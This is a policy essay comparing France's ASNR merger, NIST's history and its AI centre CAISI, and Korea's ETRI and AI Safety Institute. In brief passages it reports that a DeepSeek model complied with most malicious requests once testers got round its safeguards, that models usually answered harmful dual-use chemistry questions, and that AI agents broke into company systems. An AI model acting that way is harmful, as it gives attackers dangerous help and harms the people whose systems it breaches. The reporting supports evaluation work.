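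Supporters also pointed to the shortage of specialists. A merger doesn't train more of them, but it stops two state bodies from competing to hire the same engineers. They also argued that the public should hear from a single official source, especially in an accident, when a mayor may have to decide within hours whether to evacuate. The merged Autorité de sûreté nucléaire et de radioprotection (ASNR) now has a single crisis centre, though ASN and IRSN could probably have agreed to share one without merging.

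Opponents of the merger between ASN and IRSN wanted safety assessments kept separate from decisions. The CGT's *Annexe sur le projet de fusion ASN avec l'IRSN*, from one of France's largest trade union confederations, called this separation an internationally recognised principle. An engineer whose director has promised a decision by June may be tempted to play down a serious doubt, even without pressure from industry. The union was defending its members' workplace, but the danger is real, and rules on conflicts of interest with industry don't address it.

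Being separate from ASN also allowed IRSN to publish an opinion before ASN had decided. If ASN permitted something that IRSN had warned against, anyone could read both texts and ask why. IRSN also had to defend its warnings in public. Within a single authority, managers can settle a disagreement before outsiders know about it. Opponents of a merger feared that people who already distrusted the nuclear industry would trust such an authority less.

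The new system has some safeguards. The 2024 law requires ASNR to send its annual report to parliament's science office before publishing it, a requirement the office welcomed at another hearing in the Assemblée nationale. ASNR still publishes expert opinions, which ASNR (2025) lists month by month, as well as the opinions of its outside advisory groups. However, ASNR's *Décision n° CODEP-DFP-2026-026697* (2026) requires members of these groups to keep an opinion confidential until the authority has put it online, so the organisation that makes the regulatory decision also controls when the public can read the advice.

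### What official reviews have found since the merger

No official review has yet established whether French safety decisions have become faster or better. Gupta (2026), ASNR's director general, wrote in *2025, une première année de fonctionnement décisive au service de nos missions* that the authority would give parliament a second report on the reform in 2026 and that foreign regulators would examine it in 2027. ASNR's ethics commission began work only in December 2025, almost a year after the merger. In March 2026 the authority still had no scientific council, and its core safety departments had not yet reorganised.

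Most official findings so far concern money. *Écologie, développement et mobilité durables* (Juvin and Midy, 2025), a budget report for the lower house, puts ASNR's first budget at €359 million for 2,025 staff. This was €53 million more than the state had spent on the same tasks before, but most of the increase went on pay and on a deficit inherited from IRSN. For 2026 the government proposed to cut operating and investment funds by €13.8 million, or about 10%. Midy feared that the authority would not be able to handle the growing number of applications.

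A committee of the Sénat, the upper house, agreed. Its *Cultiver l'instinct de conservation* (2025) pointed out that nobody had presented the merger as a way to save money. The budget ministry had attributed the cut to the end of temporary funding for the merger. But the merger had cost an estimated €8.1 million, so the other €5.7 million of the cut had to come from elsewhere, and the committee said that safety work and research would suffer.

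In May 2026, ASNR's *Avis n° 2026-AV-026* (2026) reported that the plans for 2026–28 would cut about €30 million from an annual operating budget of €135 million. The authority could not reduce its support costs quickly, so much of the saving came from its technical work, particularly research. It asked the government to restore six research posts lost in the merger. A year earlier it had estimated that it would need 34 more staff by 2030, but the government now planned to cut ten posts in 2027 and 2028.

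An authority that wants more money will naturally describe cuts this way, and the state might have cut a separate IRSN too. Still, there is good reason to think that merging makes research easier to cut. Applications for new reactors have deadlines and impatient applicants, while nobody outside the authority complains when an experiment starts two years late, so a director responsible for both will usually protect the work on applications.

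The merger also changed where the money comes from. IRSN sold services partly to help maintain its skills and equipment, but some of this income was incompatible with ASNR's status as an independent authority. According to Juvin and Midy, the state budget now provides 93% of ASNR's funds. This limits the pressure that paying clients can put on the authority but makes it more vulnerable to a finance minister.

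Research has continued, however. World Nuclear News' *ASNR opens passive safety system testing facility* (2026) reported in November that the authority had opened new facilities at Cadarache in southern France. Researchers there will study passive safety systems, which rely on effects such as gravity instead of powered pumps. Many small reactor designs use these systems. Facilities like these take years to plan, so the work almost certainly began at IRSN.

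### Frank advice and advice that leads to action

A warning about a serious danger prevents harm only if the experts give it plainly and the regulator acts on it. If *p* is the chance that the experts warn plainly, and *q* is the chance that the regulator then acts, the chance that the warning works is *p* × *q*. Separating the experts from the regulator should raise *p*, because they don't answer to the person who wants the licence issued. Placing them inside the regulator should raise *q*, because they are present when it decides and their own director has to sign the result.

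With invented figures of 0.9 and 0.5 for a separate institute and 0.6 and 0.8 for an integrated one, the products are 0.45 and 0.48, so the choice makes hardly any difference. If publishing the advice before the decision makes the regulator more likely to act, and raises the separate institute's *q* to 0.6, its product becomes 0.54. Nobody has measured these chances for any nuclear regulator, but the arithmetic suggests that a separate institute without the right to publish gives up much of the benefit of being separate.

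The cases fit this only roughly. Fukushima was mainly a failure to act on a known danger, and the French critics mostly worried about frankness. BRE was legally separate from the government when it reported on the cladding panels but still was not frank, so legal independence does not guarantee frankness.

AI safety institutes without regulatory powers face the same choice, but they lack the leverage that nuclear TSOs get from regulators. A nuclear operator has to answer a TSO's technical questions because the regulator can withhold the operator's licence. Britain's AI Security Institute, by contrast, depends on developers' cooperation. Germany may keep its new institute at a distance from regulators to win developers' trust. That could give the institute better information but also make its warnings easier to ignore.

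A government could reduce this problem without a merger by requiring a named regulator or minister to reply in writing, within a fixed time, to any serious warning from the institute. Publishing the warning and the reply would recreate some of the pressure that IRSN's opinions put on ASN. Findings that might help an attacker, such as a way to make a model assist with a biological weapon, would be harder to publish. For those, the institute would need the right to send its full report to a parliamentary committee that can keep secrets.

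## NIST and the pressures on a public measurement laboratory

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a public measurement laboratory inside the Commerce Department. Congress founded it in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards and renamed it in 1988. It spends more than a billion dollars a year and does not regulate anyone. A nuclear support organisation can rely on a regulator that can withhold a licence, but NIST mostly depends on people trusting its results. A cabinet secretary once tried to remove its director over an unwelcome finding, and an intelligence agency probably used it to spread a weakened standard. NIST also runs one of the best public tests of any AI software.

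### Peanut butter and other references

NIST sells peanut butter for roughly a thousand dollars. Its chemists have carefully measured the contents, so food laboratories buy the jars to check their own instruments. If the certificate lists the fat content as 50%, give or take 1, and a laboratory measures 54%, its instrument is reading high, and the laboratory can fix the fault before testing anything for a customer. NIST sells more than a thousand of these reference materials. Nobody has to buy them, but without them two laboratories that disagreed would struggle to tell which was wrong.

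NIST also writes guidance, which private firms are free to ignore. Its cryptographic standards have more force because federal agencies must use them, so companies that want to sell software to the government build them in. It also runs open tests, in which developers submit a product and NIST publishes the results.

### The battery additive

AD-X2 was a powder, mainly sodium and magnesium sulphates, that a Californian company sold after the Second World War to revive old car batteries. The bureau had tested similar additives for decades and found them worthless. It found AD-X2 worthless too, and in 1951 it published a circular on battery additives in general. The Post Office and the Federal Trade Commission used its work in proceedings against Jess Ritchie, who ran the company.

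Ritchie's many satisfied customers wrote to Congress. They were probably sincere, because people who treat a failing battery usually also top it up and recharge it, which can revive it without any powder. The bureau therefore compared treated batteries with similar untreated ones under the same conditions. But a Senate committee had ordered separate tests from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Those tests detected some effects, which a consultant to the committee interpreted as vindicating Ritchie.

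Sinclair Weeks, a manufacturer, became Commerce Secretary in January 1953. In March he told the bureau's director, Allen Astin, to resign. Weeks complained to senators that the bureau had not been objective enough, because it ignored "the play of the market place". This was a poor complaint. Buyers can judge matters of taste for themselves, but a driver cannot see inside a battery and has only one to experiment on.

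Scientists protested, and newspapers reported that hundreds of the bureau's staff might leave. Just before Astin was due to leave, Weeks asked him to stay temporarily, and the National Academy of Sciences agreed to review the tests. Weeks made the reinstatement permanent in August. That autumn the academy's committee praised the bureau's work and agreed that the additive had no merit. Astin ran the bureau until 1969.

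Astin survived partly because other scientists could check the claims in dispute. The bureau had described its tests, the powder was on sale, and the academy could compare the evidence from both sides. Other scientists were also willing to protest on his behalf. Battery buyers gained less from the outcome, because the Post Office dropped its fraud order, the Federal Trade Commission dismissed its case in 1956, and Ritchie could keep selling AD-X2.

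### The random-number standard

Encryption software makes keys from random numbers. Computers usually produce these numbers with a generator, a procedure that stretches a short secret value into a long series of numbers that look random. An eavesdropper who can predict the series can work out the keys. In 2006 NIST published a standard containing four generators. One of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the National Security Agency (NSA), which both protects American government communications and breaks into the communications of others.

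Dual_EC_DRBG uses two published points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve, a kind of curve whose points can be added together and multiplied by whole numbers. Multiplying a point by a large number is easy, while working out which number somebody used is practically impossible. Let *s* be the generator's secret value and let *x*( ) mean the horizontal coordinate of a point. In each round, the generator does two things:

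output = *x*(*sQ*), with the first 16 bits removed

next secret value = *x*(*sP*)

An outsider who sees the output cannot find *s*. But suppose that whoever chose the points first picked a secret number *d* and set *P* = *dQ*. Then

*d* × (*sQ*) = *s* × (*dQ*) = *sP*

The holder of *d* takes an output, tries the 65,536 possibilities for the missing bits, and rebuilds the point *sQ*. Multiplying it by *d* gives *sP*, and therefore the next secret value. The holder uses a little more output to check which possibility was right, and can then predict everything the generator produces.

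Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, two Microsoft researchers, pointed this out at a cryptography conference in 2007. They did not accuse anyone of knowing *d*. Nobody has publicly proved that the NSA does, but the circumstantial evidence is strong. The generator was far slower than its rivals, and other cryptographers had already found its output slightly biased, so there was little honest reason to want it. A company could generate its own points, but only the published pair qualified for government validation. In 2013, citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, newspapers reported that the NSA had worked to insert weaknesses into encryption standards. Reuters then reported that the agency had paid the security firm RSA $10 million in a deal that made Dual_EC_DRBG the default in one of its products.

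Others can also exploit a weakness like this. Somebody secretly replaced *Q* in firewalls made by Juniper Networks, apparently in 2012, and could then have read traffic that the firewalls were supposed to protect. Juniper discovered the change only in 2015.

NIST advised against using the generator in September 2013 and removed it from the draft standard in April 2014. It also asked its advisory board to investigate, and the board recruited seven outside experts, including Ronald Rivest, a co-inventor of RSA encryption. Their reviews, which NIST published that July, found that NIST had relied too heavily on the NSA's expertise and had not dealt properly with warnings. The board concluded that NIST could ask for the NSA's advice but must be able to judge and reject it. It recommended hiring more cryptographers and keeping better records of who had proposed what. It also suggested reviewing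 NIST's legal duty to consult the NSA wherever that duty hindered good standards.

The most important advice was probably to hire people. The standard had gone through public comment, and the flaw had been publicly known for six years before NIST acted. Openness only helps an institute if its staff have the time, knowledge and standing to follow up an awkward comment, especially one about a much larger agency.

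### Face recognition tests with names attached

NIST's face recognition programme has a simpler relationship with the companies it tests. A developer submits its algorithm as finished software. NIST runs it on its own computers, using millions of photographs that the developer has never seen, and publishes the error rates under the developer's name. Developers pay nothing to take part, since NIST and other agencies that use the technology fund the work.

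In one test, algorithms judge whether two photographs show the same person. The error in the first part of the table below is the share of genuine pairs that the best algorithm rejected when it was set to accept one false pair in a thousand. In another test, algorithms search a large database for a person, and the error is the share of searches that miss someone who is in the database. The earliest figures come from government tests that preceded NIST's own programme.

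| Year | Task | Error of the best algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | Comparing two photographs | 79% |
| 1997 | Comparing two photographs | 54% |
| 2002 | Comparing two photographs | 20% |
| 2006 | Comparing two photographs | 1% |
| 2010 | Comparing two photographs | 0.3% |
| 2010 | Searching a database | 5% |
| 2014 | Searching a database | 4% |
| 2018 | Searching a database | 0.2% |

Some of the early improvement in face recognition came from better cameras and better photographs. These are less likely to explain the later jump, which came as developers adopted deep neural networks. NIST found that the best algorithms of 2018 missed about one person in 500 when searching a database of 12 million. That test used good portraits, and a blurred picture from a shop camera is much harder to match.

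In December 2019 Patrick Grother, Mei Ngan and Kayee Hanaoka of NIST published a study of how face recognition errors differ between demographic groups. They tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on about 18 million photographs of 8 million people. For many algorithms, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common in some groups than in others. When algorithms compared two photographs, false match rates were typically highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and lowest for people from Eastern Europe. Several algorithms developed in China did well on East Asian faces, which suggests that the training photographs were part of the cause. In searches of a database, black women had the highest rates of false matches.

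A bank might set its software to accept one impostor in 10,000. If the rate is 100 times higher for some group of customers, the software will accept one in 100 impostors who try to pass as a similar-looking member of that group. In police searches, the same fault puts more innocent people on lists of suspects.

Rates of missed matches varied much less, often by a factor of less than three. Some of the most accurate search algorithms also had no detectable difference in false matches between groups. The study was unusually useful to buyers because it reported results for each algorithm instead of only an industry average, so they could ask for something better and name a company that had it.

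Developers can still decline to take part, and Amazon had not submitted its Rekognition service when the study came out. But customers can see which developers are missing and ask about it. The tests also cover only the algorithm, not the whole system. A police force that searches with poor photographs, or arrests people without further evidence, can do a lot of harm even with the most accurate software on NIST's list.

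### The voluntary framework for AI

In a law passed at the start of 2021, Congress told NIST to write a framework for managing the risks of AI. The AI Risk Management Framework came out in January 2023 and divides the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. A hospital that wants software to decide which patients a doctor sees first would begin by naming someone responsible for it (govern). It would write down who might be harmed, such as patients whose symptoms the software has rarely seen (map), and test how often the software misjudges them (measure). Then it would decide whether to correct the software, restrict its use or drop it (manage).

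The framework sets no limit on how many patients the software may misjudge. In its catalogue, Fraunhofer also left thresholds to the developer but asked for specific evidence, whereas a company can follow NIST's framework quite loosely. This looseness is part of why the framework has spread so easily. Voluntary guidance can also gain legal weight without any action by NIST. A Texas law that took effect in January 2026 offers some protection in court to companies that follow NIST's supplement on generative AI.

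A new government can easily change guidance such as NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. An administration is entitled to choose what official guidance covers, but it would find it much harder to change a physical measurement, such as the fat content of the peanut butter NIST sells as a reference material. Some of NIST's AI work is closer to writing guidance than to making measurements of that kind.

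### Three names in three years

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and put it inside NIST. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to new models before and after release. Late that year it and its British counterpart published joint reports with test results for a model from each company.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed NIST's AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details* also describes a shift in its mission away from safety evaluation and towards standards and coordination with industry. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), to match the president's preferred term for AI.

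The testing continued under each name. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (May 2026) says that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and announces agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI remain in place, but MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that the centre has renegotiated them to fit the new administration's priorities.

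The centre does all this on $10 million a year, according to ABC News, which is about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 article in Transformer, puts this year's funding at about $15 million because it includes half of a two-year loan from a government technology fund. It puts the British budget at almost six times as much. Even the higher figure is only about 1.5% of what NIST spends. The centre has less than a third as many staff as the British institute, though Transformer says the centre's staff include some of the strongest technical people in Washington. One is Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety, who once led work on aligning models at OpenAI.

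The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. When Weeks tried to remove Astin over a finding, other scientists could check it, but Burns was removed before he could produce any findings, so scientists could defend only his qualifications.

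No law requires the centre to exist. In June 2026 the House science committee approved a bill that would require it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would also raise the centre's funding to $20 million, the most that a House spending rule then allowed. A separate draft law would authorise $100 million. The smaller bill is worth passing despite the modest funding, because a cabinet secretary could then not abolish the centre or change its basic duties without Congress. The White House could still replace another director.

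The bill also orders a study of whether the centre should leave NIST. Some members of Congress have considered moving it to the departments of energy, defence or state, on the grounds that the Commerce Department exists to promote economic growth. The AD-X2 affair supports their worry, since a Commerce Secretary put a company's sales ahead of his own laboratory's results. But a defence department would have strong reasons to keep results secret, and the centre would lose its connection to NIST's experience with measurement and open testing. A more independent agency inside Commerce, which the study would also consider, seems the better option.

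### What a developer can refuse

The centre cannot compel a developer to sign an agreement or hand over a model. NIST says that developers that do sign often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, which lets testers see what a model can do without first having to get around its refusals. Experts from other agencies can take part, and some of the work happens in classified facilities.

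The June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), asks companies to voluntarily provide access to frontier models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. It rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence, so a developer can take part, receive a worrying result and release the model anyway. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, warns of gaps if a major developer declines to take part or if 30 days is too short to find the problem.

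In practice, refusal might be riskier than this suggests. The Commerce Department used export controls in 2026 to block two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and the administration delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. The government evidently can stop a release when it wants to. But Transformer found that the centre was only marginally involved in these decisions, even though it seems to have tested Anthropic's model days beforehand. The important arguments were among White House staff, cabinet members and business leaders. That gives a developer more reason to cultivate powerful officials than to satisfy the people who test its models.

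The order also has the NSA's director decide, using a classified set of tests, which models are capable enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". The departments in charge must consult several officials, including the Commerce Secretary, acting through NIST's director. There is some reason for this arrangement, since the NSA knows far more about hacking than NIST does. But NIST's reviewers concluded in 2014 that it must be able to check the NSA's advice and reject it, and the order gives NIST only an advisory role in a decision that the NSA makes.

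In October 2026 Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, asked the administration for mandatory federal standards and independent tests, according to CyberScoop's *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (2026). A few states have passed their own laws on audits and incident reports.

### What the centre may publish

CAISI's best-known publications are about Chinese models. In September 2025 it reported that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models. In May 2026 it published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. These reports are useful to a company choosing a model. They are also the easiest for the centre to publish, because the results please its own government and the centre needs no permission, since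 anyone can download DeepSeek's models. Readers of these reports cannot tell how the centre's unpublished evaluations of American models turned out.

Less than a week after the testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, the Commerce Department removed the announcement from its website. Courtney Rozen of Reuters noticed the removal but got no explanation.

In June 2026 the White House stopped all of the centre's reports on models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, describes this as a pause while officials put the executive order into effect. The centre had not resumed its reports by November. In a letter, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) asked the administration to let the centre publish as far as possible, and cited its work on DeepSeek as an example of why it should. Ted Budd is a Republican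 who supports the NSA's role, so the request was not partisan.

Officials have also kept the rules for testing secret. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the White House finished its voluntary framework at the beginning of August, weeks after AI agents had broken into several companies' systems. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) found that many details remained confidential, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the framework was still unpublished. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued under the freedom of information law and reached an agreement with the government. The administration then declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information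 on AI Testing Framework*.

Some of this secrecy is justified, because published test material can help attackers and spoil later tests. But neither reason applies to a model's name, the date of its test, or whether it crossed the threshold. NIST has kept its test photographs of faces secret for years while publishing every developer's error rates.

The centre can still publish methods. In November it asked for public comments on a draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" means how much more a person can do with a model's help than without it, and "SI" stands for super intelligence. Elsewhere in NIST, the older tradition of open testing may be returning. In July the institute announced an AI Technology Evaluation that will grade models in selected areas on data it does not release (Kelley, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, 2026). Jake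 Taylor, who set up CAISI, argues for going further in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026), which calls for standardised public tests that people can interpret. He now runs an AI company, but his argument fits NIST's history. If the battery test results had been secret, nobody outside the bureau could have defended Astin on the facts.

### What industry contributes

When the institute was new, it gathered more than 200 companies, universities and other organisations into a consortium. Members sign a cooperative research and development agreement that lets them and the government share staff, equipment and findings. This is valuable to an office with so little money, because developers know how their models fail, hospitals and banks know where a failure would do harm, and specialist testing firms can write questions much faster than a few civil servants can.

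Members also bring their own priorities. Suppose a developer lends three full-time engineers to a working group on filtering dangerous questions, while a university can spare one professor for an afternoon a week to study what happens after a model's release. The filtering group will finish its guidance sooner, and its draft will reflect what the developer already does, even if nobody lobbies for that result. NIST can correct for this by choosing the topics itself and paying for work that no member volunteers to do, but both require money.

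The government can also steer a consortium. In March 2025, Will Knight reported in *Wired* that NIST had sent members a revised agreement that no longer mentioned AI safety, responsible AI or fairness, and had asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias" instead. Members who depended on the partnership could not easily object.

A separate agreement with Scale AI, a company that builds tests and training data for AI, led to DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve both good and bad purposes. Scale published it in October 2026. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the government chose chemistry as the subject and Scale contributed its experience of writing tests. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them.

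Scale ran about 30 frontier models on the questions. The typical model got about half of them right, and the best got about two-thirds. More worryingly, even when a model identified that a question might have a harmful use, it usually answered, and it was no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low. It would take an experiment with people, rather than a question set, to show whether a novice could make something dangerous with the answers.

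Scale benefits if this kind of work grows. Its head of policy told FedScoop that the company could easily build such tests "over and over again" for any subject the government cares about. Meta, which develops its own frontier models, bought 49% of Scale in 2025. There is no sign that this affected DualChem, but a government that relies on Scale for secret test questions should know who at Meta can see them. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. The request may be sincere, and OpenAI may also prefer one federal tester to many state laws. In the face recognition programme, by contrast, developers supply only the software, while NIST designs the tests, keeps the photographs and publishes the results.

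## Korea's ETRI, from mobile telephony to hosting an AI safety institute

South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI) dates from 1976. In the 1990s its engineers helped turn an untried American radio technology into a Korean export industry. Since November 2024 ETRI has also housed the Korean AI Safety Institute. ETRI develops AI models itself, whereas the measurement laboratory that houses the American AI centre has none to promote.

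### How CDMA reached the market

ETRI learned to work with manufacturers by developing a digital telephone exchange called the TDX. In the 1970s Koreans waited more than a year for a telephone line, and the country relied on expensive imported exchanges. *Keeping Pace with Globalisation* (Mani, 2005) describes how the state-owned operator, Korea Telecom, paid for the research, set the requirements and tested the results. ETRI designed the exchange and passed the technology to four Korean companies, which shared production equally.

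In 1989 the communications ministry gave ETRI $55 million to develop a digital mobile phone system, according to Voice&Data. ETRI first planned to use TDMA, in which callers on the same channel take turns in short time slots. But Bahk Hang-gu, who later led ETRI's mobile research, recalled in Korea IT Times' *CDMA comes into commercial use* that the companies with TDMA technology were reluctant to share it. Qualcomm, then a little-known American company, was willing to cooperate. Its system, code division multiple access (CDMA), lets many callers use a channel at once by giving each call a code that the receiver uses to pick it out. ETRI expected CDMA to carry three times as many calls as TDMA, but nobody had yet run a commercial network with it.

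ETRI and Qualcomm signed an agreement in May 1991. ETRI paid Qualcomm $17 million and sent it 20 engineers for a year to learn the radio technology. In return, ETRI was supposed to teach Qualcomm about networks, but Bahk says Qualcomm never asked. Qualcomm developed the phones and the radio equipment in the base stations, while ETRI took on the exchanges and many parts of the base station controllers. In 1993 Samsung, Hyundai, Maxon and the company that is now LG Electronics joined to turn the designs into products.

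That July the partners fell out because, as ETRI's *CDMA* (2015) explains, Qualcomm wanted a newer kind of exchange, while ETRI wanted to adapt the TDX, which Korean networks already used. ETRI went ahead without waiting for Qualcomm's drawings. Within the government, the commerce ministry argued for TDMA, and the communications ministry responded by bringing the CDMA deadline forward two years. According to ETRI's *The Key Player that Opened the 1 Phone Per Person Era*, the researchers had at one stage spent more time persuading people than doing research. They made the first call in April 1994, and the government adopted CDMA as the national standard the next month.

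Before the launch, the project's management group tested the manufacturers' equipment on about 1,000 items. By ETRI's account, 98% of calls succeeded, above the required 95%. The group reported to the mobile operator that is now SK Telecom, according to The Asia Business Daily's *SK Telecom, World's First CDMA Commercialization*. The future buyer therefore oversaw the acceptance test and had a strong reason to be strict, unlike the Building Research Establishment, which tested cladding for the companies that sold it. The operator opened its network in Incheon in January 1996 and in Seoul that April.

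### Why the first customer mattered

Mani argues that CDMA, unlike the TDX, did not need government purchasing because individuals could afford the handsets. But by Mani's own figures, a new subscriber paid up to $1,000 for a phone, plus a $250 deposit, a $100 activation fee and a special tax of about $50. More importantly, somebody had to order exchanges and base stations before anyone would buy a mobile phone, since the phones were useless without a network.

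The operator that did so had begun as a subsidiary of the state telephone company. It was also a partner in the research, according to the National Research Council of Science and Technology's *ETRI's CDMA Commercialization Technology Honored as a 'Milestone' by IEEE* (2024). Because the national standard meant that the operator's competitor would need the same kind of equipment, manufacturers could invest heavily in a technology that no network had yet used. Samsung alone spent more than $200 million and put 1,200 researchers on the project.

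The state took a large risk with money from operators, who had to give a share of their revenue to telecoms research, and from customers, who paid for the phones. Most of the world chose the rival GSM system, which had about five times as many subscribers as CDMA by 2004. Korean manufacturers still did well, partly because they also learned to make GSM phones.

Mani estimates that the project cost 78 billion won in research and led to 54 trillion won in sales, or almost 700 times as much. This ratio greatly overstates the return. At the exchange rates of the time, 78 billion won was about $100 million, so Samsung's spending alone was at least twice the supposed total. Sales also include the cost of making the phones. ETRI spent 160 billion won on its next exchange technology, which led to sales of only 198 billion won by the same method. CDMA succeeded with a committed customer and a fast-growing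 market, so it is a poor guide to what applied institutes usually achieve.

An AI safety test has no comparable market of its own. The closest equivalent to the mobile operator would be a large public buyer, such as a national hospital service, that promised to buy only AI systems that had gone through the test.

### The dispute over royalties

Fierce Wireless' *SPOTLIGHT* reports that Korean manufacturers paid Qualcomm 5.25% of the factory price of each CDMA phone they sold at home and 5.75% on exports. The percentage applied to nearly the whole phone, not just the parts that used Qualcomm's technology. On a $200 phone, the domestic royalty was $10.50. If the manufacturer added a camera and a better screen and charged $300, it owed $15.75, although Qualcomm had contributed nothing to the camera. Over ten years the manufacturers paid about $2.63 billion, with a peak of $566 million in 2004.

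ETRI claimed a share of Qualcomm's Korean royalties under their development agreement, and the dispute went to the International Chamber of Commerce's court of arbitration. In December 2000 the arbitrators ordered Qualcomm to pay ETRI about $80 million plus interest for the period up to that September, and a share of later royalties (Gregson, 2000, *Court rules Qualcomm must share Korean royalties*). ETRI therefore recovered almost five times what it had originally paid Qualcomm.

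The ruling moved money from Qualcomm to ETRI, but it did not reduce what the manufacturers owed or end the country's dependence on one supplier. In 2009 Korea's competition authority fined Qualcomm for abusing its position and put the company's share of the domestic market for CDMA modem chips at about 99.4%. ETRI had negotiated well for itself, but Korean companies paid for decades because of the decision to build on Qualcomm's patents. An institute that develops an AI test with a company could become similarly dependent if the company keeps the rights to the questions.

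### Salaries that depended on projects

In 1996, the year the CDMA network opened, the government changed how it paid its research institutes. Under the project-based system (PBS), an institute's basic grant covers only part of its salaries, and researchers have to win the rest by competing for projects. If a researcher costs 100 million won a year and the grant covers 40 million, the other 60 million might come from three projects that each pay for a fifth of the working year. If one project ends in June, somebody has to start writing proposals for its replacement months earlier.

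Fraunhofer's institutes also have to earn part of their income, much of it from industry, whereas ETRI mostly competed for government money. In 2003, by Mani's figures, the government supplied about 80% of ETRI's income and private companies about 11%. Researchers told Mani that since 1997 much of the government's money had come for short projects with quick results, which made it hard to plan long-term work.

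Park Se-woong, ETRI's president, made a similar complaint in September 2026. ETRI had been running about 600 projects a year, worth an average of 1 billion won each, and its researchers spent only 37% of their working time on research. Proposals and reports took up much of the rest. *박세웅 ETRI 원장 "발전성 낮은 연구 줄이고, 피지컬 AI '지능'에 집중"(종합)* (안, 2026) reports his remarks, including his criticism that ETRI's researchers worked like salespeople trying to make a living. The 37% figure doesn't isolate the effect of PBS, because researchers with secure salaries also write reports. ETRI's two most famous successes, the TDX and CDMA, came before PBS, but PBS isn't necessarily the reason ETRI hasn't matched them. Korean companies have since built large laboratories of their own, and an opportunity like mobile telephony is rare under any funding system.

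PBS had the advantage of giving researchers a reason to work with companies. An industry association surveyed 242 researchers at government institutes, and 70.7% said the system had helped cooperation with companies. The Asia Business Daily's *Industry-Research Collaboration Must Be Preserved Even After PBS Abolition* reports that 61.2% expected less cooperation once it ended. They thought small, short projects were the most likely to disappear, which was also the main worry of companies in a parallel survey. These predictions come from people who may have liked the old arrangement, but the two groups agreed despite having different interests.

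In December 2025, the government announced its policy for ending PBS. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Abolishing PBS at Government-Funded Research Institutes*, officials blamed the system for pushing institutes into repeated short projects instead of long, difficult ones. Money Today's *'PBS Abolition' Promise After One Year* (2026) describes the plan as it stood in September. State grants are to cover 70% of staff costs at 23 institutes by 2027 and 100% by 2030. Each institute will set core missions and receive large strategic projects to carry them out. Bonuses will no longer depend on the size of a researcher's contracts. The ministry promised a longer roadmap for November. Park wants projects won under the old system to make up less than 10% of ETRI's work by 2030.

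The government also intends to restrict new commissions from ministries, except where an institute's participation is essential, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Government to Consolidate Payroll into Operating Expenses for Government-Funded Research Institutes* (June 2026). In a union survey of 673 institute staff, 81.9% wanted stable funding and more freedom to decide how to use it, but 60.6% opposed tighter limits on outside projects, as 정 (2026) reported in *이재명정부의 'PBS 폐지'…지지가 분노로 바뀔 것*. Wanting to keep outside work as well as secure salaries is sensible if the government's missions turn out to be badly chosen.

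Secure salaries should help with AI safety, since someone has to keep a test up to date between contracts. But a small company that needs help testing a chatbot would normally ask for the kind of short project that people expect to disappear. Park also wants to raise ETRI's annual income from technology licences from about 60 billion won to more than 100 billion, and a free safety test would not add to that income.

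### The institute in Pangyo

The Korean AI Safety Institute opened on 27 November 2024 in Pangyo, south of Seoul. Its first director, Kim Myung-joo, was a professor of information security at Seoul Women's University. The Korea Times' *Korea's AI safety institute officially launches* quotes him as saying that the institute would help Korean companies reduce risks that could make them less competitive globally, "rather than working as a regulatory body". He had also discussed with European officials how Korean companies that followed AI laws at home might gain regulatory exemptions in Europe.

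Few AI safety institutes have regulatory powers, so the first statement is fairly ordinary. The second is more worrying, because an institute that asks foreign regulators to go easier on Korean companies has a reason to hope that Korean models do well in its own tests.

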